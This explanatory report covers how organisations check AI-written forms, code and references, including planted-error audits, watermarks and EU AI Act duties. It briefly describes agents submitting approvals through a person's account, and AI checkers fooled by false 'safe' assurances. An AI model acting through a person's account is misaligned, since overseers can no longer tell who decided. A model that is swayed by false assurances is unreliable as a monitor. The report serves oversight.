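In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, half of them with its guidance on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Telling a reviewer to "look it up" may therefore be less effective than telling her to open the hospital's guideline and compare the interval.

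The reviewer's knowledge also matters. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better only where people alone outperformed the AI. Having a pharmacist who knows the drug review the output may help more than adding an extra thinking step for someone who doesn't know it.

The evidence described earlier is mixed on whether accountability makes people check more. A hospital could still try accountability by reporting every later correction to the template's owner. The owner's L would then include some of the harm on other wards.

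### Planting errors to measure reading

Beck and Dratsch planted errors in their experiments, and an organisation can do the same in its own reviews. If reviewers catch k of s planted errors and also find r real ones, then

estimated number of real errors = r × s / k

Suppose reviewers catch six of ten errors planted in a draft and also find three real ones. The draft probably contained about five real errors, so about two remain. But ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 88 per cent. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, pooled over many documents, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent.

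The formula works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Beck's participants caught mistyped figures far more often than errors that required knowledge of the rules. A hospital that planted typing mistakes would greatly overestimate its chance of catching a wrong interval. Planting wrong intervals gives a better measure, but it takes an expert's time, and a planted error could end up in the live form. The hospital would need to list the planted errors and block release until someone has removed them all.

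Beck and Dratsch used planted errors to measure reviewers, but did not test whether people read more carefully when they know a document may contain such errors.

### What to check and record at approval

References are the easiest thing to check automatically. In Tech Policy Press, Rachel George argues that governments could require an audit of references before publishing a report, much as they require financial audits before publishing budgets. Publishers already screen manuscripts through shared systems such as the STM Integrity Hub. Russinovich's audit of research papers cost about four cents per paper, so the main burden is the time people spend on false alarms.

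Checking that a cited work exists still misses many faulty references. George cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented roughly one in five of its references, and nearly two thirds were invented or inaccurate. A perfect check for existence would have caught less than a third of the faulty references. The rates may be lower for newer models with search tools, but the check would still miss inaccurate references to real works. In the experiment, invented references were more common on specialised topics, where few reviewers would notice them.

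A second AI model can check both claims and references, but it may accept false claims. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge whether C and C++ code was secure. Some of the code came with notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False assurances that a necessary safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that the check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

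This asymmetry matters because an approval is an assurance. Liu and Gao cite another study in which labelling code as found safe or vulnerable by an earlier analysis influenced all eight models tested. A form marked "approved by the committee" might influence an AI checker in the same way, though these studies didn't test forms.

Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. The instruction that worked best at first was to treat assurances as claims to verify, but it failed on new code. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances and did no harm when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. This method also costs more because it adds a model request for every claim.

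An approval record should also name the person who decided. Manji recommends separate accounts for agents because his startup could not tell from its records who had decided. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, similarly expects AI agents that deal with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

The guidelines exempt code-review chatbots that only professional developers use, because developers can easily recognise that the suggestions come from AI. That reasoning does not apply to approvals that an agent submits through a person's account.

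A more useful record would also state what the person checked and what they checked it against, such as "interval checked against the kidney guideline, 3 March". This adds one line to the form. The record still depends on honesty, since an agent or a hurried doctor can fill in the line without opening the guideline.

### What survives copying and editing

A *provenance* record shows where a piece of text, code or data came from. The simplest kind is a sentence at the top of a document, but it is lost when someone copies only a paragraph. A *watermark* is part of the wording itself.

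Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. At many points in a text, several words would work equally well next, and the model normally uses a random number to choose one. The watermark instead computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it.

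A simplified example shows why light editing does not remove the mark. Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two words would work equally well, and the key selects one each time. Unmarked text matches the key about 50 times, give or take 5, and marked text matches it all 100 times. If an editor replaces 40 of these words, about 20 of the replacements will match by chance. That leaves 80 matches, far too many for a coincidence. If the editor replaces 80 words, there are about 60 matches, and unmarked text has 60 or more about 3 per cent of the time.

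If there are only ten choices and an editor replaces four, about eight matches remain. Unmarked text has at least that many matches about 5 per cent of the time. The real watermark is more fragile than this example suggests, because replacing a word also changes the preceding words that the next few choices depend on.

The watermark column in this table mostly follows Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

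| What people do with the text | Watermark | Written note at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the whole document | Stays | Stays |
| Copy a long passage | Stays | Lost |
| Copy one line | Too short to detect reliably | Lost |
| Edit it lightly | Probably stays | Stays |
| Paraphrase or translate it | May be lost | Stays if the writer keeps it |
| Type the number into other software | Lost | Lost |

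Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarking, told Search Engine Journal that removing the watermark from a long document takes more than light paraphrasing. Claude also attaches a signed label to files such as images, but people can lose that label by re-saving the file or taking a screenshot.

For the hospital, the last row of the table matters most. The appointments office entered "six weeks" as a setting in its booking software, so any mark in the template's text would have been lost. Factual statements also leave a model fewer free choices of wording, which makes the mark sparser where an error would do harm. Code has the same limitation, although its comments can carry some of the mark.

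A watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies could mark a press release as AI text just by using Claude to clean up or translate a human draft. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the mark. A leaflet that a pharmacist wrote and Claude translated could therefore test positive for the watermark, while an unchecked leaflet written by a model that doesn't watermark its text would not.

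The watermark also contains no information about the user or the organisation. To find copies of the template, the hospital would do better to give it an identification number and search for that number and distinctive phrases.

### Expiry dates and recalls

If a template has an expiry date, someone has to review it even if nobody has complained. If each yearly review independently has a chance d of catching an error, the error lasts 1/d years on average. At Beck's detection rates of 82 and 31 per cent, that is 1.2 years for a mistyped figure and 3.2 years for an error that only someone who knows the rules would spot. The second figure is optimistic, because a reviewer who doesn't know the rule this year may not know it next year either.

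What happens on the expiry date is just as important. For example, the European Union's AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), grants the European Commission certain rule-making powers for five years. The Commission must report on these powers before the period ends, but they renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

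A template with that rule would stay in use even if the committee forgot about it. Making the template lapse unless someone renews it requires a decision, but leaves the wards without a form if the committee is late.

Recalling a bad template is harder than setting a date. Manufacturers use batch numbers and sales records to recall a faulty product, but a pasted paragraph has neither. If the hospital has a 90 per cent chance of finding the error in each of the five places that contain it, its chance of finding all five is 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

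Keeping the interval in one place and having every form and program read it from there is more reliable. A shared source also let Eriksen protect every copy of the invented package name with one registration. However, a new mistake in a shared source reaches every user at once, so that source needs the most careful review.

Legislators use sunset clauses, and clinical guidelines carry review dates, but no published trial appears to have tested expiry dates or recalls on AI-written templates. Experience with physical products or laws also transfers poorly to these templates, because anyone can copy text without leaving a record. Scientific retraction is a closer comparison, but a discouraging one, since Hiller's review stayed in place after journals had withdrawn ten of the papers it cited.

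### Keeping machine-written text out of training data

Developers can delete pages that a detector flags, or give them less weight in training. Visokay's study of web pages, which found AI text on 32.8 per cent of English-only pages, allows a rough estimate of the effect. The detector caught 72 per cent of AI texts in one large English test and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of old English-only pages.

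| Treatment of flagged pages | Share of the remaining data with AI text |
| --- | --- |
| Keep them all | 33% |
| Count each as a fifth of a page | 18% |
| Delete them all | 13% |

These figures depend on the detector working as well on new pages as it did in the tests. Deletion would also affect some kinds of human writing more than others, because a developer would throw away more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language.

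A watermark causes fewer false alarms, but each company's key detects only that company's watermark. Anthropic can use its key to search a web crawl for Claude's output, but not for text from other companies' models. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, researchers and some businesses.

Keeping dated archives reduces the need to detect AI text, because web crawls from before 2022 contain very little of it. This is consistent with experiments in which models stayed stable when researchers retained the original data. Mixing in real medical records also limited the damage from AI-generated data. But an old archive contains no new drugs or laws, and it preserves older errors, such as the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which came from scans of 1950s papers.

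Filtering out AI-written text is a poor way to remove the six-week error. A detector would keep the leaflet containing the error if a nurse had reworded it, and delete an accurate leaflet that a model had drafted. The hospital's own search assistant is simpler to fix. Staff can correct the template and remove old versions from the documents the assistant searches, and its next answer will draw on the correction.

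### What the EU AI Act requires now

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets human overseers understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border control can be exempt from this rule.

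The transparency rules in Article 50 require companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, and require organisations that publish unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest to label it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the oversight duties and gave older systems four extra months to comply with the marking rule.

| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
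| Marking output, new systems (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling unreviewed public-interest text (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, systems already on the market (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in products under EU safety law (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |

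The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so their providers must now comply with the marking rule too. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 before December 2027. Even then, it will apply to many systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

It is uncertain how much the duty on automation bias will achieve. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce, and awareness alone is a weak remedy. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training in AI. A doctor who drafts a form with a general chatbot would probably fall outside Article 14.

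The labelling rule in Article 50 is stricter about approval than most organisations are. According to the European Commission's guidelines, published text is exempt from the label only if a knowledgeable person has examined its substance, including its facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. Cursory approval does not count, and the exemption is lost if AI changes the substance after sign-off. The hospital's public leaflet would need a label if the committee had approved it without checking the interval.

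The internal discharge form would not need a label, because text within an organisation does not count as published. The guidelines also exclude source code from the marking rule, including comments that form an integral part of the code. Forms and code are the materials that staff and coding agents copy most directly, so the law does not require labels on much of the AI output that becomes procedure.

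The guidelines also do not require a history of who changed or approved a text, though companies may keep one. They say that marks should not carry information about the creator. An organisation that wants to know who accepted "six weeks" must therefore record this itself.

Compliance is also still developing. GeekWire reports that about 190 organisations signed the EU's voluntary code on transparency, but only 82, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the section on marking. Others may comply by different means. Some critics argue that watermarks must make writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, that quality suffers only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many lines on a discharge form are far below that threshold.

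### When labels and signatures become routine

People can stop noticing a label that they see every day. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and recommends adjusting notices to the situation. Signing can also become automatic, as the 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that participants often found the steps that most reduced over-reliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome, which gives staff on a busy ward a reason to switch them off.

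A second signature is useful only if it adds a second reading, and it can make review worse if the reviewers rely on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer who reads a draft catches 80 per cent of its errors, and that reviewers miss errors independently. One reviewer who reads every draft misses 20 per cent of errors. Two reviewers who each read only half the drafts together miss 36 per cent (0.6²), while two who read every draft miss only 4 per cent.

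Experiments also suggest that warnings and forced steps work. Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced the errors people picked up from a faulty AI, and Buçinca's forcing steps reduced over-reliance. But such experiments test people who have just encountered the warning or extra step, so they don't show whether it still works on people who have clicked past it every day for a year.

The content of a label probably matters as much as how often people see it. If 900 of a hospital's 1,000 forms are labelled "AI-assisted" and 5 per cent of those contain an error, staff must check 20 labelled forms, on average, to find one with a mistake. The label "interval not yet checked against the guideline" appears on fewer forms and identifies what staff need to check. They can remove it once they have done so.

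Planting errors can show whether a safeguard has become routine. A hospital could plant the same kinds of error when it introduces a second signature and again a year later. If the catch rate has fallen back to where it was before the change, the second signature takes up staff time without helping them catch more errors.
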